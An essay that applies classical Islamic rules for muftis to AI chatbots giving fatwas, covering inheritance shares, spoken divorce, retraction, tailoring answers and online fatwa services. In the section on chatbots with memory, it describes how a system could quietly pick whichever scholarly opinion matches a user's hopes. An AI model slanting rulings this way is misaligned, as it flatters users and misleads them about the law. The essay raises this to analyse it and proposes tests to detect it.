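When asked about speculative theology, such as whether God's speech consists of letters and sounds, the mufti should give no detailed fatwa and should tell the asker to hold to the faith in general terms. Al-Ghazali compared those who draw ordinary people into such debates to someone who invites children who swim badly into the deepest part of the sea. This response differs from "I don't know" because the mufti may know the answer but withholds the details because they could harm the asker. Ibn al-Salah allowed a detailed answer if it was short and clear, the asker sincerely wanted guidance and came from people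 who seldom argued, and people obeyed the mufti's fatwas.

A chatbot cannot easily tell whether those conditions hold. Withholding the debate would also achieve little when the user can read al-Ghazali's arguments elsewhere. Many readers will also think adults are entitled to read them. A chatbot can describe the debate as a debate, without telling a worried user which position his salvation depends on.

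Al-Nawawi forbids muftis to answer a question before giving it the investigation it deserves, and forbids people to consult a mufti known for such haste. A mufti who already knows the answer from meeting the question before may reply at once. Mansour, in *التعجل في الفتوى* ("Haste in Fatwas"), similarly defines haste as a qualified mufti's hurry that leads him to contradict God's ruling, whether or not he hurried on purpose. So a chatbot that answers from the first passage it finds is hasty, but one that looks up the right passages and checks them is not, even if it replies in two seconds.

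The rule against answering when angry, hungry or tired also protects careful thought. Al-Nawawi accepts a fatwa given in such a state if the mufti feels he has still answered correctly, though he calls it bold to give one. Al-Lumai would let a distracted mufti answer clear questions but require him to postpone difficult ones.

### An order of steps, and one estate

The manuals give these rules as separate points. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta comes closer to a procedure with four stages. The mufti forms a picture of the case, classifies it under a heading of the law, finds the ruling, and issues it once he has checked that it violates no definitive text, consensus or aim of the law. In those stages he always ends by answering. With the other possible outcomes added, the order could be this:

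1. Does somebody have to act on the answer? If not, the mufti may decline.
2. Should a mufti answer this kind of question in detail? If not, he refers the asker to a specialist or, in speculative theology, keeps to general terms.
3. Does he have every fact that would change the ruling? If not, he asks. If he cannot reach the asker, he answers conditionally or writes that he needs to know more.
4. Does he know the ruling, or at least which opinion is stronger? If not, he refers the asker to another mufti, and if there is none, he waits.
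5. Has he thought the matter through with a settled mind? If not, he postpones the answer.
6. He gives a definite answer to every part of the question that has passed these tests, and says which parts are still open.
7. If he later finds that he was wrong, he tells the asker.

*The Fundamentals of the Science of the Principles* (2009), a textbook by the Saudi scholar Ibn Uthaymin, contains a useful test case. A man dies and leaves a daughter, a brother and an uncle who is his father's full brother. Suppose the daughter asks a chatbot how to divide his estate of 240,000 riyals.

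The first two steps raise no difficulty, because she has to act on the answer and inheritance is ordinary business for a mufti. At the third step, the mufti doesn't know which parent or parents the brother shared with the dead man. The daughter receives half the estate, 120,000 riyals, either way. If the brothers had the same father, the surviving brother takes the other half and the uncle gets nothing. If they shared only a mother, the brother gets nothing and the uncle takes the remaining 120,000. Ibn Uthaymin tells the mufti to ask which it is, or to answer for both cases.

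A chatbot could find the right question by dividing the estate under each possibility and comparing the results. A full brother and a half-brother on the father's side would inherit the same amount here, so it needs to ask only whether the two men had the same father. It should also ask her to list the relatives again, as Ayyub would have done, because she may have left out her mother. As the widow, her mother would take an eighth, 30,000 riyals, leaving 90,000 for the brother or the uncle.

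Al-Nawawi says muftis do not usually add that an heir must not be an unbeliever or the killer of the deceased, because people already understand this. What an answer can leave out depends on who is asking, so a chatbot whose users include converts with Christian brothers could not assume they know these exclusions.

The fourth step is to check whether the system can state the ruling correctly. The Sunni schools agree about this estate, but Shi'i jurists would give the daughter all of it, so the chatbot also needs to establish which law the family follows. AI models differ in how readily they abstain when they are unsure. A model that abstains should name an office or a scholar who takes inheritance questions, since "consult a scholar" doesn't tell the daughter whom to contact. The fifth step is to check the shares, preferably with a calculator like Fanar-Sadiq's, before sending the answer.

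If she replies that the brothers had only a mother in common, the chatbot can tell her that she and her father's uncle each receive 120,000 riyals once the family has paid any debts and bequests, and that the brother does not inherit in this case. Al-Nawawi wants the words "in this case" so that nobody concludes that such a brother can never inherit. He also wants the answer to specify the shares. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta gives "It must be divided according to the shares prescribed by Allah" as an example of a reply that confuses the asker.

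If she did not know who the brother's father was, the chatbot could still rule that half the estate was hers and explain that the other half had to wait until she had asked her relatives about the father.

### Taking a ruling back

Suppose a mufti misread the daughter's reply and awarded the second half to the brother. If he notices before the family divides the money, al-Nawawi requires him to tell her, and once she knows, she may not act on the first answer. If they have already divided it, the remedy depends on the kind of mistake. Sunni jurists agree that a daughter excludes a half-brother on the mother's side, so the mufti's answer contradicted decisive evidence. He must still tell her, and the family must undo the division.

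A mistake has milder consequences when qualified jurists disagree on the point. What the asker has already done stands, because one jurist's reasoning does not cancel another's. Ibn al-Salah made an exception for a mufti who follows a school and discovers that he has contradicted its founder's clear words. According to the Hanbali jurist Abu Ya'la, cited by Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, a mufti who changes his mind on a disputed point need not tell an asker who has already acted. Dar Al-Ifta also quotes the caliph Umar's advice to a judge that it is better to retract an opinion than to persist in error.

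Muslim jurists disagreed about who should pay when a mistaken fatwa causes a loss. The Shafi'i scholar Abu Ishaq al-Isfarayini held a qualified mufti liable if he had contradicted decisive evidence. An unqualified one owed nothing, because the asker should not have consulted him. Al-Nawawi found this doubtful. Hanbali jurists took the opposite view, that the unqualified mufti is liable and the qualified one is not. Ibn al-Qayyim compared the unqualified mufti to an untrained man who practises medicine and is liable for the harm he does. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta prefers the Hanbali view, partly because liability would frighten qualified people away. If a chatbot counts as unqualified, Abu Ishaq's rule would leave the loss with the user, while the Hanbali rule would suggest that whoever offers the service should pay.

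A mufti in a medieval town could send someone to find the asker and correct a wrong ruling. If a company discovers that its chatbot has been dividing estates incorrectly, the chatbot may have given the wrong answer to thousands of people in different words. Some of them had no account, others have deleted the conversation, and many have already paid out the money. The company could publish a correction, but few of them would see it. To reach them individually, it would have to keep a searchable record of what they asked. That record would include questions about adultery, debt and lost faith, and Dar Al-Ifta counts keeping askers' secrets among a mufti's duties.

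Al-Nawawi's distinction would at least reduce the work. If a ruling contradicted what all jurists accept, the service would have to try to reach everyone who received it, including those who had already acted on it. If the service changed a ruling on a disputed point, it would only need to tell those who had not acted yet. When it gives a ruling on something like an estate or a divorce, it could ask users whether they want it to keep their contact details in case it has to correct the answer.

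Users are easier to reach if they come back when the same problem recurs, but they may not think to do so. Al-Nawawi holds that someone who meets the same situation twice need not ask again, because he can presume the mufti's view has not changed. A chatbot's user cannot safely presume this, since the underlying model may have changed.

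## How far should a ruling depend on who asks, where and when?

A mufti can give two people different answers to the same question without making a mistake. Ibn al-Qayyim held that a fatwa changes with time, place, custom and circumstance. In the passage where he says this, translated by Abu Amina Elias (2014) in *Ibn Qayyim on Fatwa*, he mostly warns that a scholar who doesn't know people's customs and tricks will be fooled into taking the oppressor for the oppressed.

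Al-Qarafi had made the point about place two generations earlier. *Importance of Context in Religious Fatwas* quotes his advice to muftis: "Do not cling to what is written in books for your entire life." If a stranger comes from another region, he says, the mufti should ask about the customs there and answer by them. Ibn al-Qayyim agreed, adding that a mufti who rules from books alone does more harm than a physician who treats everyone from the same medical book, whatever their country and constitution.

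### What changes and what stays fixed

Abu Hanifa let a person buy a house after seeing only one of its rooms. Islamway's *Understanding Imam Ibn al Qayyim's Statement* explains that houses in Iraq then had identical rooms. Abu Hanifa's students required buyers to see more, because builders had begun to vary the rooms. Both rulings had the same reason, that a buyer should know what he is buying.

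Many jurists apply the doctrine only to rulings of this kind, which rest on custom. Islamway's *Is it correct to think that fatwas may vary according to time* cites the modern scholar Muhammad al-Zuhayli, who lists what cannot change: the basic commands and prohibitions of the Quran and hadith, the pillars of Islam, the rules of worship, and matters of belief. Ibn al-Qayyim himself counted duties, prohibitions and prescribed penalties as fixed. Yet Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta reports that the Prophet forbade amputating a thief's hand during a military campaign, and that the caliph Umar suspended the penalty in a year of famine. It explains that the first case only delayed the penalty, because the thief might otherwise have fled to the enemy.

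Rules in scripture that seem to depend on a custom are harder to classify. Brown's *How Much Does Islamic Law Change When Customs Change?* compares two rules about clothes. The Prophet condemned robes that trail on the ground, explaining that their wearers were showing off, so most scholars today allow trousers that reach below the ankle. He forbade men to wear silk without giving a clear reason, so scholars uphold that ban even where silk no longer signals wealth. Sometimes the facts behind a rule change. The Prophet said to leave a stray camel alone, since it could survive until its owner found it. According to Yaqeen Institute's *A Sober Second Thought*, the caliph Uthman later had such camels seized and sold because people had become willing to claim lost property that wasn't theirs.

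Brown also traced a quotation, circulated on social media, in which Abu Yusuf, one of the founders of the Hanafi school, seems to say that a ruling from scripture should change if it was based on an Arabian custom that has since changed. A reader could use that to argue that daughters should inherit as much as sons. Brown found the quotation only in a commentary by an Ottoman judge who died in 1935, and considers it a loose paraphrase. Abu Yusuf had been discussing whether traders should measure certain goods by weight or by volume, and almost all Hanafis rejected his view even on that. Modernists such as Fazlur Rahman do argue for looking past the letter of a Quranic command to its moral purpose, but they cannot cite Abu Yusuf in support. A language model trained on the posts could easily repeat the misquotation.

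### A divorce spoken in anger

Al-Nawawi forbids a mufti to rule on oaths, acknowledgements of what one person owes another, and other matters that depend on wording unless he comes from the speaker's town or knows its usage as well as its people do. Suppose a man swears off meat and then eats fish. The Quran calls fish meat, but in many places people don't mean fish when they say "meat", and many jurists would follow the local meaning.

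Divorce raises the same problem with more at stake, because a Muslim husband can end his marriage by speaking. In 2018 Egypt's Grand Mufti said that Dar Al-Ifta received at least 4,200 questions a month about divorce (Egypt Today, 2018). Suppose one comes from a woman who writes that her husband lost his temper last night and told her she was divorced. He now says he didn't mean it, and she wants to know whether they are still married.

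| Fact | How it can change the ruling | What her message says |
|---|---|---|
| His exact words | "You are divorced" is explicit, while a vaguer phrase may not count | Only her summary |
| What the words mean where he lives | A phrase that is vague elsewhere may be the usual way to divorce there | Nothing |
| What he intended | This can decide the matter if the phrase was vague | He "didn't mean it", which may only mean that he is sorry |
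| How angry he was | A man who had lost his reason has not divorced her | He "lost his temper" |
| Whether anyone forced him | Most schools disregard a divorce spoken under threat, but Hanafis count it | Nothing |
| Earlier divorces | After a third, he cannot take her back | Nothing |
| Whether they have consummated the marriage | If not, he needs a new contract to take her back | Nothing |
| Their legal school and country | Jurists and courts differ on several of these points | Nothing |

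A divorce ruling can depend on small differences in wording. Asked about a husband who intended a divorce and a wife who agreed, Jordan's Iftaa' Department says on Aliftaa.jo that "Consider yourself divorced" is not a valid divorce. An English summary could easily turn that phrase into "he told me I was divorced". In Parallel Quran's *Muwatta Malik*, Malik approves a report that "You are haram [forbidden] for me" counts as three divorces, while Shafi'i jurists would ask the husband what he intended by it. If he had only shouted "Leave!", a Maliki mufti would accept his oath that he wasn't thinking of divorce.

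Ibn al-Qayyim distinguished three degrees of anger in a man who pronounces divorce. The divorce counts if he is annoyed but knows what he is saying, and does not count if he is so enraged that he doesn't know. In the third case, he knows what he is saying but is too angry to stop himself. Most jurists count this divorce, but Ibn al-Qayyim did not.

Her message fits three cases, and the ruling differs in each. If the husband used the explicit words, knew what he was saying, and had never divorced her before, most jurists consider them divorced. He can still take her back without a new wedding if they have consummated the marriage and she is in her waiting period, which usually lasts three menstrual cycles. If this was the third time he divorced her, they may not remarry until she has married another man, consummated that marriage and seen it end. If he was beyond knowing what he said, they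 are still married.

A chatbot could ask her for most of the missing facts, as the manuals would require. But only her husband knows what he intended, and he may remember it differently now that he is sorry. Human institutions can question him. Al-Monitor's *Egypt trains marriage registrars to investigate divorces* (2021) describes a course that taught registrars to look into a spoken divorce before making it official.

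Meerangani, Rosele and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Realm of Fatwa* that AI systems cannot weigh local custom, intention or the public interest, because they rely on statistical patterns rather than moral judgment. The claim about custom seems too strong. A model trained on text from many countries may know more local usages than a mufti who has lived in one city, though it must find out where the husband comes from to apply them. Intention is harder to weigh, but a mufti who gets the same message from the wife cannot weigh it either until he has spoken to the husband.

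### When a mufti fits the answer to the person

The law itself depends on the husband's words and state of mind. Al-Nawawi also passes on stories in which a mufti adjusts his answer to the kind of person asking. In one, Ibn Abbas told one man that a murderer cannot repent and told another that he can. He explained that he had seen a desire to kill in the first man's eyes and wanted to prevent it. The second man had already killed and came humbly, and Ibn Abbas did not want to drive him to despair.

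Al-Saymari drew from this the rule that a mufti may deter a layperson by giving a harsher answer than he believes is correct, if the words can bear another interpretation. For example, if a man asks whether he would face retaliation for killing his slave, the mufti may say "we will kill you", even if he doesn't think the law prescribes execution, because "killing" has more than one meaning.

Ibn Abbas's answer to the first man was deceptive, because the man was supposed to believe something that Ibn Abbas denied to the second, though most people would forgive a misleading answer that stopped a murder. Ambiguous wording doesn't make an answer honest if the listener isn't meant to notice the ambiguity. In other reports, Ibn Abbas seems to have really believed that a deliberate murderer cannot repent, in which case the second man received the adjusted answer. Either way, he could have told the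 first man something true and nearly as frightening, such as that nobody who kills while planning to repent can count on being forgiven.

The case for deceiving is weaker still when the answerer is a chatbot, because it has not seen the man's eyes and will often mistake a novelist or a frightened relative for someone planning a crime. A secular chatbot would be deceiving in much the same way if it told a user who had drunk one beer that driving after any alcohol is illegal, in a country where it isn't. The user may stay at home that night, but if he looks up the law, he will have less reason to believe the next warning.

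A man rashly swore to have sex with his wife during the day in Ramadan, without sinning or having to make amends. Since fasting rules out sex in the daytime, he seemed bound to break either the fast or the oath. Abu Hanifa told him to travel with her, because a traveller need not fast. The answer was clever but also true, and Abu Hanifa could have given it to anyone who had sworn the same oath.

Al-Nawawi approves of such solutions when the mufti's intention is sound and the device is not doubtful. He quotes the early scholar Sufyan, who thought knowledge consisted of concessions from a reliable person: "As for strictness, everyone is good at it." He condemns a device called the surayjiyya, by which a husband tells his wife that whenever he divorces her, she will already have been divorced three times. If he later divorces her, the three earlier divorces mean she was no longer his wife, so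 the new one is void. But a void divorce cannot trigger the three earlier ones. Supporters concluded that he could never divorce her.

Favouritism is a separate fault, and a mufti can commit it without saying anything false. Al-Nawawi forbids him to hunt for doubtful concessions for someone he wants to help, or to be strict with someone he wants to harm. He also warns against writing down only what supports the asker. If a mufti finds the angry husband a way to keep his wife because they are friends, and tells the next man with the same facts that his marriage is over, the mufti has wronged the second man even if respectable jurists support both answers.

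Tailoring a ruling is easiest to defend when the mufti could tell the asker why his answer differs from someone else's, such as "You were travelling and he was not." "You looked dangerous" fails this test because the answer would stop working once the man knew the reason, and "You are my friend" fails because it has nothing to do with the law.

### A chatbot that knows its user

Some details a chatbot stores from earlier conversations would improve a ruling. If the woman had told it last spring about an earlier divorce, it could warn her that this one might be the second or third. If it knew she lived in Amman, it could ask about the phrase that Jordan's muftis do not accept.

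The chatbot might also learn from the same memory that she loves her husband and dreads being alone, or that she has been looking at flats and hopes the marriage is over. These facts don't affect whether she is divorced, but they could affect the answer, because AI systems tend to tell users what pleases them. The chatbot could do this without saying anything false, by choosing Ibn al-Qayyim's opinion on anger for a woman who wants to stay and the majority's for a woman who wants to leave. Each would receive a respectable ruling from a real scholar, and neither would know that the chatbot had chosen it to match her hopes.

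Muftis can also be tempted to give the ruling the asker wants. Ibn al-Salah thought a mufti should not accept a gift from someone who wants a particular fatwa in return. A company that depends on satisfied subscribers faces similar but steadier pressure, even if no user offers a bribe.

Muftis had a safeguard that chatbots with memory lack. Al-Nawawi tells the mufti to write his answer on the same sheet as the question, for fear of trickery. A second mufti could then read both and judge whether the answer was right, and al-Nawawi requires him to strike out a clear mistake if he can. When a chatbot draws on a year of conversations, a reviewer who reads only the question and answer misses much of what shaped the answer. Two users who compare their answers may be unable to tell whether the difference comes from the law or from something one of them said months earlier.

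Developers can partly test whether a system's rulings depend on the right facts. They can send it the same divorce question many times, changing only the wife's hopes, name or income, and see whether the ruling changes. Then they can change the husband's words or the number of earlier divorces, and check that the ruling changes when it should. Such tests work well for invented users but are less informative about real ones, whose histories are long and private. It would help if the chatbot listed the facts it had relied on under each ruling, so that the user could show both the ruling and the list to a mufti, though the system might leave out the facts that actually decided the ruling.

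### One public answer, or many private ones?

Publishing a single answer for everybody would remove most of these problems. Scholars could check it, and anyone could see whether a neighbour had been treated the same way. An articulate user would get no better ruling than one who writes badly. People would also gain less from telling a slanted story to get a favourable ruling, which a husband, for example, can screenshot and use against his wife. Ibn Abidin, a nineteenth-century Hanafi jurist whom Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta quotes, complained of people who got a fatwa in their favour and brandished it at an opponent who did not know what it said.

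Egypt's President Sisi proposed that a divorce should count only if it took place before a registrar, so that two words said in anger could not break up a family. Egypt Today reports that Al-Azhar, the country's leading Islamic institution, refused to abolish spoken divorce. The proposal would have created a uniform rule, replacing nearly every row of the table with one fact that anybody can check. But the lack of a certificate would not reassure a couple who believe that the spoken words ended their marriage before God.

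Ibn al-Qayyim's comparison with the physician is the main argument against giving everyone the same answer, because a ruling that ignores the facts treats different cases alike. In *What is fatwa?*, Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta tells muftis to find out whether they are answering one person or a whole community, since the two need different answers. A fatwa for one person may rest on a necessity and lapse when that necessity ends. Elsewhere, Dar Al-Ifta gives the example of a man who will die unless he drinks alcohol. The mufti lets him drink, but nobody should post that answer as the general ruling on alcohol.

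These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because only the rule, including its conditions, has to be public. A service could publish its position on each degree of anger and each common phrase, and say which school it follows, before it knows who will ask. The user's facts would then determine which part of the rule applies to her, and the service could not switch schools to give her the answer she hopes for. The chatbot could still adapt its tone and practical advice to her, for instance by being gentler if she is frightened. Publishing the conditions would teach some dishonest people what to say, as Abu al-Hasan feared, but they can already find most of it in books.

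Published rules will not settle some cases, because somebody has to judge how angry a man was or whether a need was real. If a husband says he can't remember what he shouted, his wife needs a person who can sit down with both of them.

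## What changed when people began to seek fatwas online?

Since the 1990s, Muslims have sought fatwas from websites where human muftis answer their questions. These services show how fatwas change when the mufti and the asker no longer meet, even without AI. For example, a wife who asks a website about her husband's angry words cannot bring him to the mufti.

In the manuals, the asker takes the answer home on his own sheet of paper. Most online muftis answer without seeing the asker, and the site usually keeps the answer where anyone can read it.

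### Three kinds of service

Some sites grew up around one scholar. Ebrahim Desai, a Hanafi jurist in South Africa, founded Askimam.org and answered questions there with his students. For *Prayer, Dreams, and Sex*, Svensson (2024) collected all 23,694 fatwas on the site in December 2022, the oldest from June 2000. The yearly number fell sharply from 2021, the year Desai died.

IslamOnline brought many muftis together. An organisation in Qatar launched it in 1997, and mainly Egyptian scholars ran it under the jurist and television host Yusuf al-Qaradawi, according to Tsourlaki (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence on Sunni Islam's Fatwa Issuance in Dubai and Egypt*. Visitors could search old fatwas by subject or mufti, or request a new one through a form, according to the article *IslamOnline.net*. Psychologists, doctors and sociologists also answered questions, because the founders thought some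 needed knowledge that muftis don't have. When a team shares the incoming questions, somebody suitable is more likely to be free, but the asker may not know who will reply. The team can also change, as it did in March 2010, when the Qatari owners dismissed the Egyptians, complaining that their approach to Islamic law was too moderate. The English pages stayed online unchanged.

State offices take questions by telephone as well as online. Tsourlaki reports that Al-Azhar's fatwa centre in Cairo received more than 677,000 telephone and electronic requests in 2019, or over 1,850 a day. Answering them at ten minutes each would take nearly forty muftis working eight hours a day, every day of the year. Tsourlaki also cites Egyptian researchers who reported that demand had forced the country's other big fatwa office, Dar Al-Ifta, to use unqualified or non-specialist scholars. *Islamic Chatbots in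 the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that official bodies in the United Arab Emirates offer fatwas through a website, an app, WhatsApp and text messages.

One advantage of the telephone over a web form is that a mufti can ask a traveller when she is setting out and hear the reply at once. A mufti who works from a form has to write back and wait, or answer without knowing.

### How an answer to one person reaches strangers

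A man in Leicester, say, delivers restaurant meals that sometimes include beer. He asks a fatwa site whether he may do this, explaining that he has two children, owes rent and has applied for eleven other jobs. The mufti replies that he should keep looking but may continue the deliveries until he finds other work, because his family has no other income. An administrator titles the exchange "Is it permissible to deliver food orders that include alcohol?" and files it under finance. Three years later, a student in Toronto who wants some holiday money finds the page through a search engine and reads that such deliveries are allowed.

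Entries on Askimam.org generally have a number, the date, the asker's country, a title, the question, the answer and one of 47 categories, though some lack the question. Svensson found that questions averaged 131 words and titles 15, so a visitor who reads only the titles sees very little of what the asker wrote.

The student may have done nothing wrong. Mohd Yusob and Ali point out that a fatwa serves anyone in the same situation. But the student has to decide for himself whether his situation matches the driver's, and he may not realise that the driver's debts were the reason for the answer. Ibn al-Salah would not let even a man who had memorised a book or two of law make that kind of comparison for other people.

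Muftis can protect such readers by writing for them too, and many do. Caeiro, in *Cyber-Muftis, Digital Fatwas, and the Ongoing Transformation of Religious Authority*, observes that the internet lets muftis educate whole populations, and that search tools and office routines help them standardise their answers. But the driver then gets a less personal reply. It may say only that Muslims must not carry alcohol except in necessity, which leaves him to work out whether his own case qualifies.

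An archive also leaves out most of the questions that muftis declined. Svensson found 48 entries on Askimam.org marked as unanswered, about 0.2% of the total. When the site gave a reason, it was that the question was not in English, was off topic or concerned sex. Nobody outside the site knows how many other questions went unanswered. A reader who knew muftis only from this archive would think that they almost always answer, although Malik often said "I don't know".

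A language model trained on such archives could reproduce the same impression. Svensson describes a project that gathered more than 850,000 questions and answers from ten Arabic sources to train a "virtual mufti". The researchers chose sources they considered trustworthy, which in practice were Sunni sites that leaned towards Salafism, a movement that wants to return to the practice of the earliest Muslims. A system trained on them would probably present Salafi positions as simply Islamic.

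### Who asks, and why

About 44% of the questions on Askimam.org came from Western countries. The site accepts only English, so this figure does not show that Western Muslims are more interested in fatwas than Egyptians or Indonesians are. It fits the common explanation that people go online when they live far from a scholar, but many of the Western questioners may live near a mosque.

Svensson used a language model to group the titles by subject. The largest group dealt with what is allowed in business, food and drink. Dreams, the meaning of names, and sex were also among the fifteen largest groups, although the site had no category for any of them. Questions about dreams came disproportionately from the West, perhaps because people there don't know anyone who interprets dreams. Talaq (divorce) and inheritance came up more often than expected in questions from Africa, nearly all of which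 came from South Africa. Svensson suggests that South Africans use the site for practical matters of Islamic family law.

The regional differences are weak evidence. For every region except Africa, Svensson counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce it up to one time in ten. With 53 subjects, about five could stand out by luck in each of those regions. He also worked from the titles, which the administrators had written, and left out more than a quarter of them because they didn't fit any group.

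Privacy seems to matter a great deal to people who seek fatwas online. In 2008 Askimam.org announced that it would no longer answer sexual questions, but Svensson found no significant drop in them afterwards. *The Changing Face of Islamic Authority in the Middle East* (Nielsen, 2016) reports that the most popular fatwa on another site, Islamway, concerned women's sexual desire and had 1.3 million views. Some of those visitors were no doubt just curious, but others presumably had a question they would not have asked an imam they knew.

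Muslims in Indonesian cities seek fatwas online because it is quick and easy, according to Wahid (2020) in *Rumah Fiqih Indonesia*. In Britain, women told researchers that digital media had improved their access to religious discussion, and people in areas with few Muslims valued streamed events and courses. *Digital British Islam* (Bunt, Cheruvallil-Contractor and colleagues, 2025), which reports both findings, draws on ten focus groups, an online survey of 2,000 people, interviews with twenty Muslim organisations and influencers, and fifteen diaries.

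Caeiro found that the weaker party in a dispute is much more likely to consult a mufti, online or offline. A wife in a difficult marriage asks more often than her husband does, and a worker more often than an exploitative boss. Weaker parties hope to persuade the mufti and then use the fatwa to change their situation. For a woman whose local imam is her husband's uncle, a mufti in another country may be the first to listen to her. But he hears only her side and may know nothing of the family or its customs.

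People also ask for things that no fatwa can provide. Islamweb, which belongs to Qatar's religious affairs ministry and has the world's largest online collection of fatwas, receives requests for marriage counselling, career advice, exorcisms and money to get married. Caeiro reports that its muftis have to define what they are competent to answer and leave the rest to other specialists.

### How people judge who is answering

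Someone seeking a fatwa in a medieval town could find out who had taught the mufti, but people online have to rely on other signs. Participants in the study by Bunt and colleagues liked being able to contact scholars directly but distrusted self-appointed ones: "all you need is a camera and a thobe", the long robe that many preachers wear. Abdul Azim Ahmed of the Muslim Council of Wales told the researchers that slick production now somewhat overshadows the ijaza, a teacher's licence that used to show a scholar was legitimate. The project's summary does not give the number of participants who shared these views.

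Caeiro reports that users often know that scholars disagree, can tell the sites apart and pick one with the orientation they want. Some go further and argue with the scholar. *British Muslims Navigating between Individualism and Traditional Authority* analyses comments by about 150 people on an online article in which Haitham al-Haddad, a British-based scholar, condemned attractive headscarves. Some agreed because he had cited the Quran and hadith. Others demanded a hadith that clearly required black. Several objected that a man shaped by Saudi Arabia could not know what a colourful scarf means in Britain, where, they said, it has no sexual connotation. This last objection relies on local custom, which al-Qarafi also emphasised. People who post comments are more opinionated than most readers, so the comments are better evidence of how such arguments go than of how common they are.

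Even a fatwa published online under a famous name may be fake. Nielsen recounts how Muhammad al-Urayfi, a preacher with millions of Twitter followers, had to disown a fatwa that allowed fighters in Syria to marry temporarily for sex. He said somebody had posted it in his name on a copy of his website.

Users may not know who writes their answers. Tsourlaki surveyed 55 Sunni Muslims who used English and Facebook, and asked who they thought wrote the fatwas sent by message or online chat. Nineteen said senior muftis, 23 said junior muftis, seven said imams and six said computers.

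### Do people obey, compare or shop?

Critics of online fatwas worry most about fatwa shopping, in which someone consults several muftis and keeps the answer they like best. Abouseif (2026), in *Fatwa in the Age of Digital Transformation*, says this was once rare but has become easy and even expected. Abouseif, who heads an imams' academy in the United States, describes people who are told no by one mufti and go to another who says yes, and others who read fatwas as entertainment without meaning to act on them. These are an experienced imam's impressions, and he gives no figures.

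In Tsourlaki's small survey of 55 people, 30 looked for fatwas in online collections, 16 contacted a large institution and 9 went to their local imam. Twenty-three said they applied stored fatwas to their own lives. Yet when Tsourlaki asked why they would trust or reject a fatwa from a robot, almost everyone who wrote an answer stressed how complex an asker's personal circumstances are. Tsourlaki concludes that people repeat the traditional conditions for a fatwa without worrying much about whether anybody meets them, and that most are comfortable "shopping" for fatwas.

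The survey shows that people read fatwas written for somebody else, but not that they kept searching until they found one that permitted what they wanted. A person may open several pages because the first was unclear, or may choose the strictest answer to be safe. People who answer a survey about fatwas on Facebook are also more likely than most to look for fatwas online.

The study of British Muslims opens with a group chat that fits none of the usual descriptions of how people seek fatwas. A woman in a queue asks her friends whether fish in beer batter is halal. One friend says her husband considers it disliked but allowed, and adds that a shaykh had permitted food that could not make anyone drunk. Another is googling fatwas and says they forbid it. The first woman replies that she has eaten it. She was hungry, and the strict answer either came too late or did not persuade her. She didn't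 compare the proofs or weigh one mufti against another.

In the same study, a member of a Salafi web forum describes a more disciplined habit. He reads both sides of a disagreement but adopts only positions held by a circle of scholars he respects, and he follows those scholars on matters he has not studied. He set this limit before he knew which answer he would get.

People may also use different sources for different kinds of question. Ali-Reza Manji, a 24-year-old Shi'i Londoner, told Hyphen (2023) that he checks web forums when he is unsure of a ruling but would rather take personal matters to a scholar at his mosque. *Between Clicks and Clerics* (Yılmaz, 2025), a book on young Muslims in Britain, Australia and the United States, likewise calls digital inquiry "a supplement, not a replacement".

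Caeiro also describes people who ask whether a job or income they already have will count against them after death. They can only lose by asking, so someone who simply wanted the easiest ruling would have no reason to raise the matter. Caeiro does not say how many people ask this either, but the questions are common enough to make it doubtful that people want only permission.

None of these studies tracked what people did after asking their question. An archive records the question and the answer, and a survey records what people say they do. To measure fatwa shopping, researchers would have to ask people what answer they were hoping for, log the pages they read, and find out which ruling they followed. If people stopped searching soon after a lenient answer but kept going after a strict one, that would be good evidence of fatwa shopping.

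### Did the web weaken the scholars?

Nielsen argues that seeking fatwas online has weakened established religious authorities. Clerics on government payrolls, he says, have lost ground to "media clerics", who owe their influence to popularity. His main example is a 2014 campaign in which Egypt's Grand Mufti asked people to stop calling ISIS an Islamic state and to use "QSIS", for "Qa'ida Separatists in Iraq and Syria". By spring 2015, #ISIS had appeared on Twitter about 400,000 times and #QSIS 78 times.

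The result was humiliating, but the name people use for a terrorist group is weak evidence of whose rulings they follow about fasting. Nielsen says a cleric has authority if people change what they think or do because of him, whether or not he is right or entitled to rule. A state mufti can have little influence over political language but a great deal over family life. Three or four years after the campaign failed, the Grand Mufti's office was still receiving thousands of questions about divorce every month.

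Half of the Arabic-speaking clerics in Nielsen's internet sample had a doctorate, typically in one of the Islamic sciences, so the newcomers are not mostly amateurs. Nielsen claims that online collections of fatwas are replacing local clerics as the main source of guidance. His evidence is the size of the collections and the number of views, which don't measure how many people have stopped asking their imam.

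Caeiro sees less of a break. Religious authorities were slow to go online, but the most popular fatwa sites now have ties to recognised scholars, institutions or governments, which has limited the fragmentation many people expected. Indonesia had moved in a similar direction by other means. *Online Fatwa in Indonesia* (Hosen, 2008) notes that individual scholars there still gave fatwas, but three large organisations increasingly dominated the work. But *Strengthening the Trust and Authority of Fatwa Institutions in the Digital Era* found mostly negative online reactions when one of the three, the Indonesian Council of Ulama, ruled on vaccines, cryptocurrencies and boycotts of Israeli products. People who were content with those fatwas had less reason to post about them, and some who complained may still have complied.

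According to *Ayatollahs Online*, the internet strengthened Lebanon's senior Shi'i jurists against their rivals in Iran while also allowing self-styled ayatollahs to multiply. Almost anyone can now publish a fatwa, but answering hundreds of questions a day and keeping the answers in order for twenty years takes a large organisation. Local scholars probably have the most to lose because they lack archives and camera crews, though they can still talk to both husband and wife in a marital dispute.

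### What carries over to chatbots

People have used fatwas written for strangers for more than twenty years, so chatbot users will probably act on answers that don't quite fit them. On a fatwa site, an attentive reader can at least see the original questioner's circumstances, such as the Leicester driver's debts. A chatbot addresses the user directly, which makes a general answer look like a personal one.

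A chatbot could do better than separate muftis at helping people who split up their problem. Abouseif describes someone who asks one source about bank interest, another about working for a company that owns a bank, and a third about a housing loan in America, and never puts the answers together. Muftis on different sites cannot know about the other questions. A chatbot that received all three in one conversation could point out that they are related and ask the person what he is planning to do.

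Chatbots also make shopping for fatwas easier and harder to notice. On the web, a person who wants a different answer has to find a different mufti, and knows that he has done so. With a chatbot, he can ask again with more emphasis on his hardship. If the answer changes, he may believe, perhaps correctly, that he has explained himself better.

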